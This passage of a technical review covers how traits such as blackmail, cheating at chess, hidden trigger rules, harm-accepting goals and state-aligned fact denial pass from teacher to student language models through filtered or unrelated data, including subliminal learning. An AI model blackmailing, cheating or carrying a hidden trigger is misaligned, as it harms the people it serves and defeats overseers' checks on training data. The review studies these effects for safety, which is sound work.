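With invented values of $b = 25$ per cent, $k = 100$ and $n = 500$, the student blackmails 29 per cent of the time if the teacher's role-play responses teach a rate of 30 per cent. Deleting those responses sets $n$ to zero and lowers the rate only to 25 per cent. Replacing them instead with responses that teach a rate of 2 per cent lowers it to 6 per cent, because the student has 500 examples that contradict what it would otherwise infer.

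The same formula applies to the other two runs. If a different model wrote everything else, $b$ is 2 per cent. Deleting the role-play prompts then leaves the rate at 2 per cent, and adding the teacher's role-play responses raises it to 25 per cent.

Google DeepMind fairly calls these groups of prompts sufficient for the traits, but calling them necessary is misleading. The traits remained when the team deleted the prompts altogether, so the student could learn each trait from Gemini's other responses. The presence of counterexamples prevented the student from learning them.

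The evidence for a specific source is stronger for date confusion than for blackmail. No other group of prompts affected date confusion by more than its size would predict. Almost every group affected blackmail, including 89 prompts from a safety dataset that Gemini or Olmo had refused to answer. Training on Gemini's responses to those prompts and Olmo's responses to the rest increased blackmail, though Gemini's responses made up less than 1 per cent of the data. The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it readily plays a role, which would explain why the role-play prompts had an effect but doesn't obviously explain why the refusals did.

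### Seven possible explanations

The team had started with seven explanations for why filtering fails. Its results weaken several of them, at least for some traits.

| Explanation | How the trait reaches the student | After the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Mild examples | Weak forms of the trait escape the filter and generalise to stronger ones | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | Unrelated data carry the trait between models that started from the same weights | Unlikely, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash started from different weights |
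| Persona from pretraining | SFT teaches the model that it is Gemini, and it adopts what it has read about Gemini | Unlikely in a simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
| Persona from post-training | The remaining responses still suggest an assistant that would have the trait | Still possible |
| Gaps in the prompts | The SFT data don't cover the situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Possible only for negative emotion |
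| Bad prompts | Some prompts cause the trait whichever model answers them | Possible only for negative emotion |
| Fixed by pretraining | Any SFT data would produce the trait | Wrong for date confusion and blackmail, but pretraining may contribute to negative emotion |

For date confusion and blackmail, the remaining explanations are mild examples in the data and a persona from post-training, the idea behind the persona selection model. They are hard to tell apart because deletion would fail under either one. If every response contains a little of the teacher's readiness to play a role, deleting the most obvious cases leaves thousands of fainter ones. If the responses together suggest a certain kind of assistant, they will still suggest it after a few hundred are deleted. The team finds the smooth effect of random mixing slightly easier to explain with a persona, but a trait spread thinly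 through the data would also produce it.

The team published this work as an informal update. They chose the groups of prompts by guesswork and by testing parts of the Olmo data, so a systematic search might have found other groups with equally large effects.

### An open replication

In July 2026, an independent researcher repeated much of this with open-weight models. The researcher collected a teacher's responses to 20,000 prompts in the same proportions as Olmo 3's SFT data, then used LoRA to fine-tune a student from a different model family on those responses for one epoch. Subliminal learning is an unlikely cause here too, because the teacher and student come from different families.

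For blackmail, the teacher was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every trial. The student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion weights and had already been post-trained. The test used a version of the scenario in which the model's goal conflicts with the company's plans.

| Nemotron's training data | Blackmail |
|---|---|
| No further training | 4.7% |
| Gemma's responses | 25.8% |
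| Gemma's responses, with 844 role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Gemma's responses, with the role-play prompts answered by Qwen3.5-9B | 8.7% |

Deleting the role-play prompts, which were 4.2 per cent of the data, made no difference, while replacing the responses removed about four fifths of the increase. The rise to 25.8 per cent is well supported because that figure combines three training runs with different random seeds, which gave between 21 and 31 per cent. Even after the replacement, the student had more of the trait than Qwen3.5-9B, which wrote the new responses and blackmails in only 2 per cent of trials.

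The researcher also tested a trait closer to the political preferences discussed earlier. Qwen3.5-9B often repeats the Chinese state's claims on subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs, and denied about 44 per cent of the documented facts in a set of 90 questions. Before training the student, the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, on Qwen's responses, the researcher had another model remove every example that touched on sensitive Chinese subjects. This removed only 4 of the 20,000 examples.

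| Llama-3.2-3B's training data | Documented facts denied |
|---|---|
| No further training | about 1% |
| Qwen's responses after filtering | about 35% |
| Qwen's responses plus 660 prompts about China answered by Qwen | 48% |
| Qwen's responses plus the same 660 prompts answered by Gemma 3 27B | about 5% |

Almost all the increase therefore came from responses with no obvious connection to China. It may still have come from more general political material, as early follow-up experiments suggest. The untrained model is also an imperfect comparison, because a base model can avoid denying anything by wandering off the question. The contrast between 35 and 5 per cent is more informative, although the 660 new answers may have taught the student some of the facts as well as a more honest attitude.

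In the test of negative emotion, Qwen3.5-9B-Base learned from the outputs of Gemma 3 27B. The researcher deleted every example in which a judge found any negative emotion, 1,011 of the 20,000. The student's replies still averaged 0.68 on the scale from 0 to 10, higher than those of a student of Llama 3.1 70B. Combining several passes of the judge removed 1,988 examples but lowered the average only to 0.63. Nearly all the newly flagged examples had scored just 1 or 2.

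This seems to contradict Google DeepMind's finding that the teacher hardly affected negative emotion. The choice of models may explain the difference. Gemma 3 27B is an unusually distressed teacher, and a student based on Qwen starts with less of the trait than one based on Gemini, so the teacher's effect is easier to see.

The experiment also tested whether the student became distressed because it thought it was Gemma. The researcher deleted all responses that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names. This stopped the student from identifying as Gemma, but it was just as distressed as before. The student therefore doesn't need to identify as Gemma to acquire the trait, which is consistent with the earlier result that a Qwen model calling itself Claude kept its own positions on China.

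### Failed transfers and unreliable judges

Some traits did not transfer. Qwen3.5-9B-Base blackmailed in 0 to 1 per cent of trials after training on the same Gemma 4 responses that had affected Nemotron. Llama-3.2-3B blackmailed once in 30 trials, but it was too weak to handle the scenario and often produced gibberish. Weakness explains Qwen's result less convincingly, because Qwen engaged with the emails and dismissed those about the affair as personal. Date confusion could not be replicated because none of the available teachers showed it. Three Gemini Flash models did not show it in the same test either. The test may have been too small to detect it.

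A larger commercial test, reported in Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, found no transfer of Chinese censorship from teacher to student. CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, trained a student for financial work on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which refuses many political questions or gives answers favourable to China. When asked about Uyghur detention camps, the teacher answered that there was no evidence they existed, while the student described the evidence for them. CTGT compared the models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one about something else, and used judge models from four developers to assess the answers.

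This doesn't refute the result with Llama. Answers about option pricing are unlikely to reveal much about a teacher's political attitudes, whereas Olmo's prompts include plenty of ordinary conversation. CTGT also tested only one pair of models. But its result does show that a model distilled from a Chinese model for a narrow purpose won't necessarily inherit its politics.

Judges affect these results both by filtering the training data and by scoring the trained students. In the original test of negative emotion, GPT-5-mini came within one point of Claude Sonnet 4's score for 78 per cent of 260 responses. That is close enough to tell a calm reply from a breakdown, but it is less reassuring for the replication, where the average of 0.68 came mostly from replies that scored 1 or 2. Averaging thousands of replies removes random errors, but not a judge's tendency to read mild apologies as distress.

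The blackmail scores can also include mistakes. In one trial, a judge flagged Llama-3.2-3B for blackmail when it had written a message in the voice of another character, who was threatening his mistress. Such mistakes matter little at a rate of 26 per cent but could account for most of a rate of 1 or 2 per cent.

### When no set of examples is responsible

If a trait already exists in the base model, there may be nothing in the SFT data to filter out. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested this on seven behaviours of Olmo 3, including leaning liberal, presenting both sides and telling users that their feelings are valid. They trained the 7B base model with LoRA on 25,000 examples from Think's SFT data. For each behaviour, they used several methods to rank the examples by likely influence on it, deleted the top 10 or 25 per cent and trained again.

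Filtering was usually no better than deleting examples at random. Only about 0.2 per cent of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings", yet deleting the top 10 per cent of examples didn't reduce how often the model produced "your feelings are valid". Refusal was the only behaviour that filtering clearly reduced.

The methods could find bad data when it was clearly different from the rest. The researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. A judge model flagged 5,837 of the bad examples, and deleting everything it flagged lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 18.7 per cent to zero. Deleting a random half of the data lowered it only to 13.9 per cent.

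Training on coding problems alone produced all the behaviours except refusal, though some were weaker. Rosser and Lee suggest that the base model could already act as an assistant with most of these behaviours, and that almost any SFT data would bring them out. This is plausible because Olmo 3's base model was trained on instructions and reasoning traces before SFT. Filtering worked somewhat better when the researchers started from an earlier checkpoint that had not been trained on that material.

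In that case replacing responses may not help either. Rosser and Lee removed all the bold formatting from the training data, and the model still used bold as often as before. In a quick replication, however, a reader reduced the model's use of bold by removing it from the right part of the data. The small training run is another limitation, since the student gave a usable answer only about half the time, compared with 98 per cent for the published Olmo 3 Think.

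Filtering can sometimes reveal the trait itself. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a filter removed between 39 and 84 per cent of the outputs from teachers with a planted bias, but at most 3 of 400 from the control teachers. For one trait, outputs for only 22 of 60 prompts survived. Even if each surviving output looked harmless, the pattern of missing prompts could still give the student information about the teacher. The evidence that this happened is weak, and with larger models the trait passed on even when the filter kept most of the data.

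### Correct answers from a biased teacher

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) removed this possible source of information by giving every student the same questions. Tang and Yen trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 scenarios in which a goal conflicts with people's safety, one to accept the risk of harm and the other to avoid it. Both versions and the original then answered science and engineering questions unrelated to safety, and the researchers kept only the questions that all three could answer correctly.

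The students came from other model families or an older generation of Qwen. In a separate test, each had to choose between pursuing its goal and avoiding a risk of harm to people. The table shows how often two of the students avoided the harm.

| Student | Taught by the harm-accepting version | Taught by the original | Taught by the harm-avoiding version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
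| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

A filter for correctness would pass every one of these training answers, and a filter for dangerous content presumably would too. The effect was much weaker with a Mistral teacher, and Granite students of the Mistral versions barely differed from each other. The effect also didn't extend to whether students complied with harmful requests. The transfer was therefore fairly specific to the kind of decision the researchers had trained into the teachers.

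Having another model paraphrase the answers didn't remove the effect. When Granite rewrote them, the Qwen2.5-7B students of the two opposed teachers still differed by 26.5 points, compared with 27.7 without rewriting. When Ministral-8B rewrote them, the gap was 17.3 points. The rewriter also influenced the student. The original teacher's answers made the student more harm-avoidant than it was before distillation when Granite rewrote them, and less harm-avoidant when Ministral did.

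Part of the signal lies in individual words. At about 2 per cent of positions, the two opposed teachers would have continued the same text differently, often with an ordinary word such as "rather" or "hold". When Tang and Yen excluded those positions from the loss, the gap between the students fell from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Excluding the same number of random positions didn't reduce the gap. The remaining gap shows that these positions don't carry the whole signal. A filter that deletes whole responses can't target the part they do carry.

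The trait also transferred when the students wrote the answers themselves and a teacher only scored them. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 28.4 per cent of the time after the harm-accepting teacher scored its answers, compared with 35.8 per cent after the harm-avoiding teacher did. The gap is much smaller than with the teachers' own text.

### Making a sibling without the trait

This evidence suggests that a developer who wants a student model without one of its teacher's traits should keep the relevant prompts and replace the answers. Deleting the prompts avoids the work of getting new answers, but it leaves the student without examples of how to behave in the situations where the trait matters.

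It is hard to know which prompts are relevant. A developer might have thought to add questions about China to correct a student's views on China, but few would have guessed that role-play affects blackmail. For a preference between two airlines, the relevant prompts could be requests for travel advice, product reviews or something less obvious. Developers can avoid this problem by replacing a random share of the answers, but they have to replace more of them. When Tang and Yen replaced half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original teacher's, the Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm 47.4 per cent of the time, about the same as a student of the original alone. For Granite, they had to replace three quarters of the answers to get a similar result.

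The replacement answers pass on traits of the model that wrote them to the student, as the rewriting experiment shows. They can also damage the student's mathematical reasoning, as in the borrowed-style experiments in *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* Both effects are reasons to replace as few answers as possible, and to take the replacements from a model whose other habits are acceptable.

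Training on good examples after the trait has formed is less reliable. Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned the finished Gemma on 650 calm responses that it had written when given reassuring instructions, and its distress did not decrease. DPO on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated responses, which also trained the model away from the frustrated ones, lowered the share of highly frustrated replies from 35 to 0.3 per cent.

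Even DPO didn't remove these traits completely. When Soligo and colleagues had the corrected Gemma continue a response that was already extremely distressed, 38 per cent of its continuations still scored 5 or more. In Tang and Yen's experiments, DPO on general safety data raised harm avoidance in every student, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher still scored lower than the student of the original (39.3 against 52.1 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B). Two models with the same base can therefore go through the same corrective training and still differ because different teachers generated their earlier training data.

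## Transfer through unrelated data when teacher and student share a base model

When a teacher and student start from the same weights, the teacher can pass on a preference through data with no visible connection to it, such as lists of numbers. This is called subliminal learning. It doesn't require a cue in the text that different model families can both pick up. The Llama student that learned to deny documented facts must have relied on such a cue, because its teacher was a Qwen model.

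### Owls in number sequences

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, discovered the effect with a simple procedure:

1. Tell a model in its system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask it to continue number sequences such as "285, 574, 384".
3. Discard every reply that isn't a plain list of numbers in the required format.
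4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining replies, without the owl instruction. This copy is the student.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

*Nature* published the study in April 2026. According to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students of GPT-4.1 teachers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time. Students of a teacher with no favourite named that same animal or tree 12 per cent of the time. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports a gain of 48 percentage points for owls.

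The same thing happened when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. Cloud and colleagues also took a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code and had it write reasoning traces for math problems. They kept only traces that reached the correct answer and contained nothing misaligned. The student still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of aligned teachers did not. Number sequences from a misaligned teacher had the same effect, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

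To check that the filter hadn't missed any hints of the trait, the researchers asked language models to detect it, both by classifying examples and by reading many of them in a prompt. Neither method worked reliably, and the researchers found no hints when they read the examples themselves.

The strongest evidence against a hidden hint about owls in the numbers is that the effect depended on the student's base model. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. A hint that any model could learn should have changed the Qwen2.5 student too.

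The one exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed preferences to each other. Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. This pair is the most relevant here because the two models are separate products. In most of these experiments, the teacher and student are copies of one finished assistant, so they are more alike than models that share only their pretraining. If that explanation for the GPT pair is right, the effect can survive a good deal of separate post-training.

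### Why a small step moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem about why shared weights should matter. A first-order version takes only a few lines.

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that both models start from, and $f_\theta(x)$ the outputs of a model with weights $\theta$ on input $x$. The teacher's training changes its weights by a small amount $\Delta$. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$, the teacher's outputs become

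$$f_{\theta_0+\Delta}(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + J\Delta.$$

The student still has the weights $\theta_0$. It trains to reduce half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's, and the gradient of that loss at $\theta_0$ is $-J^\top J\Delta$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes the student's weights by

$$s = \eta J^\top J \Delta.$$

To see whether the student moved in the teacher's direction, take the inner product of the two changes:

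$$\Delta^\top s = \eta\, \Delta^\top J^\top J \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so for any input $x$, including a list of numbers, the step can't point away from the teacher. The squared length is zero only if the teacher's training left its outputs on $x$ unchanged. The usual loss for language models puts another matrix between $J^\top$ and $J$, but the result still can't be negative.

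If the teacher acquired its trait by a gradient step on some loss, then the teacher's update $\Delta$ points in a direction that reduces that loss, and the student's update $s$ does too, at least slightly. To first order, imitating the teacher on number sequences therefore can't weaken the student's preference for owls, and it will usually strengthen it a little.

A model with two weights and the output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ shows how weak the guarantee can be. Suppose the teacher's training raised $w_1$ by 0.01 and $w_2$ by 0.02, and the student imitates the teacher on the input $(5, -2)$. The teacher's output on that input is higher by $0.05 - 0.04 = 0.01$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the student's weights change by $0.0005$ and $-0.0002$. The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the inner product of the student's and teacher's weight changes is still positive (0.000001), and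 the student finishes slightly nearer to the teacher. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student would move in the same direction but overshoot, finishing slightly further from the teacher than it started.

The proof requires the shared starting point. If the student starts from other weights, where its outputs have derivatives $K$ instead of $J$, the part of its step that comes from the teacher's trait is $\eta K^\top J\Delta$. The inner product of this part with $\Delta$ is $\eta\,(K\Delta)^\top(J\Delta)$, which can have either sign.

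Real training departs from these assumptions in almost every respect:

- The student takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and the proof covers only the first.
- A teacher that merely has an owl instruction in its prompt has exactly the same weights as the student, so $\Delta$ is zero. The theorem applies only if the instruction acts like a small change of weights.
- The student usually sees the tokens that the teacher happened to write, not its full probabilities. On average these give the same gradient, but with a lot of noise.
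- Most developers use Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately, and this can turn a positive inner product negative.

The theorem also doesn't specify how large the effect is, so it would still be true if every student moved towards its teacher by an amount too small to measure.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens after the first training step in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise the digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and was trained only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised an average of 55 per cent of real digits over 100 runs, compared with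 10 per cent for guessing.

The imitation gradient and the digit gradient had a positive cosine similarity in 78 per cent of steps, but the average was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. When the researchers removed the shared component from each step, the student copied the extra outputs as well as before, but its digit recognition fell to 10 per cent. A tiny alignment can therefore have a large effect if it persists. This network is far simpler than a language model, but the student trained with Adam for about 300 steps, so the result doesn't depend on the single step of plain gradient descent that the theorem assumes.

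The timing looks similar in language models. *Liminal Training* (2025) found that two small Qwen models acquired the trait abruptly, within the first 10 to 20 training steps. Kitkana and Arora also saw the fastest learning early, when alignment was highest.

### What the student learns from the numbers

Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer of a teacher's preference to a small number of divergence tokens, which occur where teachers with different favourites would have written different next tokens. If a teacher that prefers owls and one that prefers cats would both continue with 384, that token carries no information about which of them wrote it. Masking the divergence tokens during training removed the effect. An early proposal was that some number tokens are entangled with animal words, so that raising the probability of "087" also raises that of "owl". But as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues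 (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Schrodi and colleagues found that students acquired the trait without any entangled tokens in the data.

Positions of this kind also carried part of the trait in *Imprinting*, where teachers and students came from different model families. So they locate the signal in the data, but they don't explain why training on numbers would make a model prefer owls.

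Blank and colleagues propose an answer to that second question. They measured how the owl instruction shifts a model's activations, on average, while it reads requests for numbers:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \text{mean}_x\big[h(\text{owl instruction}, x) - h(\text{neutral instruction}, x)\big],$$

where $h$ stands for the activations. This is a steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behaviour when researchers add it to the activations. They then measured how fine-tuning had shifted the student's activations. For every trait, the student's shift came to resemble the teacher's vector more and more during training, while in students of a neutral teacher the similarity stayed near 0.1.

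In this account, the instruction adds a vector to the teacher's activations. The vector makes the teacher talk about owls and, because of how this model happens to be wired, also slightly changes which numbers it picks. A student with the same wiring can reproduce those numbers by learning the same vector, which also makes it like owls. This account also fills a gap in the theorem, because adding a fixed vector to the activations is equivalent to a small change of weights.

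Blank and colleagues tested this account in both the teacher and the student, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma 3 4B. When they removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote, its numbers lost nearly all their effect on the student. When they undid the learned shift in the student, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared. The account also predicts which animal preferences will transfer. Preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs didn't transfer, and the vectors for these four animals never changed the original model's favourite. Across 16 animals, the vector's effect on the original model and the amount of transfer had a correlation of 0.75.

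Hadley and Gultepe (2026) partly disagree in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. They trained Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B students on numbers from two kinds of teacher, one with a steering vector and one with an instruction. Students of the steered teachers copied the vector at the same layer where the researchers had applied it. Students of the instructed teachers acquired the preference just as well but showed no such copy.

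The two groups used different vectors, which may partly explain their different results. Hadley and Gultepe took theirs from prompts like "Tell me about owls", so they compared students of instructed teachers with a vector that had not been applied to those teachers. Blank and colleagues computed theirs from the instruction itself. But Hadley and Gultepe also tried to train a steering vector directly on the instructed teachers' numbers, and the difference in vectors less easily explains why that failed too.

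Experiments with random noise support the idea that the model's weights link numbers to animals by accident. When researchers added noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Noise should have weakened the effect if the numbers were related to the animals in some meaningful way, as nine might be to cats.

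### The Qwen and OLMo test

If the vector's effect on numbers is an accident of one model's weights, then another model's vector for the same trait should be no help in predicting those numbers. Blank and colleagues checked this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. They extracted vectors for four animals and six emotions in each model. Each model, steered with its own vector, then scored text that one of the two had written under the matching instruction. The measure was the relative fall in loss,

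$$\frac{L_{\text{unsteered}} - L_{\text{steered}}}{L_{\text{unsteered}}},$$

which is positive if steering makes the text easier to predict.

A model's vectors reliably helped it predict its own text. OLMo's vectors made Qwen's numbers harder to predict and had no effect on Qwen's ordinary text. The account requires this result, but the experiment tested only prediction. The researchers did not train a student from one family on data from the other.

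They then repeated the test with Olmo 3 Instruct and Olmo 3 Think, and this time the vectors lowered the loss in every combination, on both numbers and ordinary text. The two models still seem to have enough internal structure in common for one to pick up information from the other's numbers, even though their training has differed by millions of examples since they split. Whether training one model on the other's numbers would change its behavior is untested.

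### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is a by-product of fine-tuning with LoRA. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 number sequences at many LoRA ranks. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and weak at very low and high ones. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, while the preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

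Transfer also depended on the system prompt. The table shows how often the student named a wolf at rank 32. The prompts differ mainly in whether they tell the model that it is Qwen or ChatGPT.

| System prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

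Nief and colleagues report a rate of 8.9 per cent before training. The figures for mismatched prompts hardly change with the rank, so they probably show how often Qwen names a wolf under each prompt anyway. Almost all the transfer is in the two cells where a named prompt matches. A student can therefore show a preference for wolves when prompted as ChatGPT but not when prompted as Qwen, its default. Replacing the name with Claude gave rates of up to 75.8 per cent, while a prompt of meaningless sentences gave at most 10.8 per cent.

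The researchers traced most of the effect to the word "Qwen" in the model's prompt. Switching on the LoRA weights only while the model processed that word restored most of the preference, while switching them on everywhere else left little of it.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found subliminal learning without LoRA and without shared initial weights. They used much smaller models that had never been through post-training, mainly Pythia with 160 million weights and an OLMo with one billion. For these, researchers have published versions that differ only in their initial weights or only in their pretraining data. (The Pythia versions that supposedly had different initial weights turned out not to, so Tang and colleagues had to train their own.)

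They trained thousands of students under many settings and compared each with controls that had learned from an unbiased teacher. The table shows how many students beat every control, and the typical increase in the animal's probability among those students.

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
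| Pythia: initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: everything | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: initial weights, but not the text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: the text, but not initial weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| Teacher and student from different families | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance would produce far fewer such students in every row, so the effect is real even between families. But it is small there. The median among only the successful runs is 2.5 points, compared with an owl effect of 48.

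Tang and colleagues use "initial weights" to mean the random weights before pretraining, while the theorem requires the teacher and student to have identical weights when the student starts to imitate. Only the rows where the models share everything meet that condition. The other rows show that the condition isn't strictly necessary, but the drop from 35.3 to 6.0 shows how much it matters.

### Whether both results can hold

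They mostly can, once the title of the LoRA study is read more narrowly. The two groups ran quite different experiments:

| | Nief and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Finished assistants with 4 and 7 billion weights | Base models with 160 million to 1 billion |
| Source of the teacher's preference | An instruction in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
| Test | Share of written answers that name the animal | Probability of the animal as the next token |
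| Training all the weights | No effect | An effect in Pythia-160M |

The second test easily detects a shift in probability from 1 to 3 per cent, which the first can easily miss. That could also explain why Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen. The theorem assumes that the teacher's weights change, which happens when the teacher is fine-tuned but not when it is given an instruction. Some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models came after training so long that the students got worse at predicting ordinary text, which no developer would accept.

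Transfer does not always require LoRA. Kitkana and Arora found it when they trained every weight of their digit network, and so did Tang and colleagues in Pythia. In other experiments, it appeared at every LoRA rank and with all weights trained, once the learning rate was right and there was enough data. But Blank and colleagues saw no transfer when they trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, so the effect seems at least harder to get without LoRA in assistants of about this size.

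Findings also conflict on the role of the optimiser. Blank and colleagues found that the trait transferred with Adam but not with plain gradient descent. Tang and colleagues did see transfer with plain gradient descent, but at a much higher learning rate.

Llama-3.1-8B is perhaps the best illustration of how much the settings matter. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in it. Hadley and Gultepe searched for good settings, used 30,000 sequences instead of 10,000, and got students that named the teacher's animal almost every time. Failing to find the effect in one model with one training setup is therefore weak evidence that it can't occur in that model. However, a result from a search over settings doesn't show what an ordinary training run would do.

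The models also seem to differ in which patterns in the numbers cause the transfer. Tang and colleagues replaced each number in the training data with a random draw, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. This kept 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. Earlier work had found that merely shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. Smaller models may learn from how often each number appears, while larger ones may need the whole sequence.

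Tang and colleagues also tried a form of distillation in which the student generates the text and the teacher scores every possible next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But this method trains the student on the teacher's probability for the word "bear", even if the word never appears in the text. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, almost no preference passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to the 410-million-parameter one once the researchers excluded animal names from the scoring. The bear result is therefore a doubtful example of transfer through unrelated data. In other studies, preferences have also passed between model families through ordinary text.

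### Skills, contradictory text and related traits

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer a skill rather than a simple trait such as a favourite animal. They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3 to 97.6 per cent. This teacher then answered 11,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca, and the researchers removed anything about letters or spelling.

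A student trained on those answers counted correctly 44.1 per cent of the time. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts, scored 26.6 per cent. When the researchers restricted LoRA to the attention layers in both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8 per cent. Nemotron, a model from another family, gained nothing from the Qwen teacher's answers (9.5 per cent, against 9.3 for its control), although it could learn to count from direct training.

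This is closer to real distillation than number sequences are, since the data are normal answers and the student sees only the text. It also casts doubt on the steering account. No prompt the researchers tried raised the original model's score above 29.8 per cent. The best single vector they could train reached 48.8 per cent, but it got nothing right when the count was higher than in its training examples, while the student still got 11.1 per cent right. A single vector may therefore be enough to produce a preference but not a skill.

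The same researchers also trained students on the teacher's probabilities instead of its text, which makes transfer stronger. In this way they transferred a hidden rule (answer in French if the prompt contains a woman's name) and a tendency to cheat at chess. Students of the cheating teacher tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether the content of the training text could cancel the trait. They instructed a GPT-4.1 nano teacher to love dolphins, then had it paraphrase sentences insulting dolphins, including one that called them "vicious bullies". A judge model discarded unfaithful paraphrases. The student still became fonder of dolphins than a student of a neutral teacher, by 18.1 points, compared with 19.1 points when the paraphrased sentences were about other things. For eagles, the increase was slightly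 larger with insults than with unrelated text (12.8 against 11.1 points). Preferences for three other animals transferred weakly or not clearly at all, even through unrelated text.

That looks like the opposite of Google DeepMind's finding that replacing a few hundred of Gemini's answers removed the trait. But a different model wrote those replacements, so they carried none of the teacher's habits, whereas the dolphin-loving teacher wrote its own counterexamples. Paraphrasing also does little to change a model's opinions, since the neutral teacher's insulting paraphrases didn't make its student like dolphins any less.

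The student may also pick up a preference close to the teacher's rather than the same one. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours, animals or cities and measured how the student's probability changed for all 30. The teacher's favourite gained the most in 24.7 per cent of 900 cases, compared with about 3 per cent expected by chance. When another option gained more, it was often closely related to the favourite. For example, a teacher that loved emerald raised the student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". A developer who checked only whether the student had inherited a liking for one airline could miss that it now preferred a similar one.

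### Preferences that pass through a judge's scores

In reinforcement learning, the student receives none of the teacher's text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether the student can still acquire a judge's preference. The student, a small Llama or Qwen model, wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers. A judge, built from the same model but made to prefer one animal, scored each list, and GRPO trained the student on the scores. A second run used the same starting point and prompts but a judge that preferred a different animal.

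Let $B$ be the student's log-odds for the first animal over the second. To first order, one training step changes it by

$$\delta B \approx \eta \sum_i A_i k_i,$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of rollout $i$, as defined for GRPO earlier, and $k_i$ measures how much more probable that rollout becomes when the student's weights move towards the first animal. The preference gets through if the judge gives higher scores to the lists that happen to have a high $k_i$. It needn't intend anything. Judges given an animal by instruction or by training tended to favour syllables that shared letters with the animal's name, for example.

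Kim and Choi ran 48 versions of the experiment and excluded two because the lists were unsuitable. They established transfer in 17 of the remaining 46. In two versions, they tried removing only the difference between the two judges' scores, and the effect disappeared in both.

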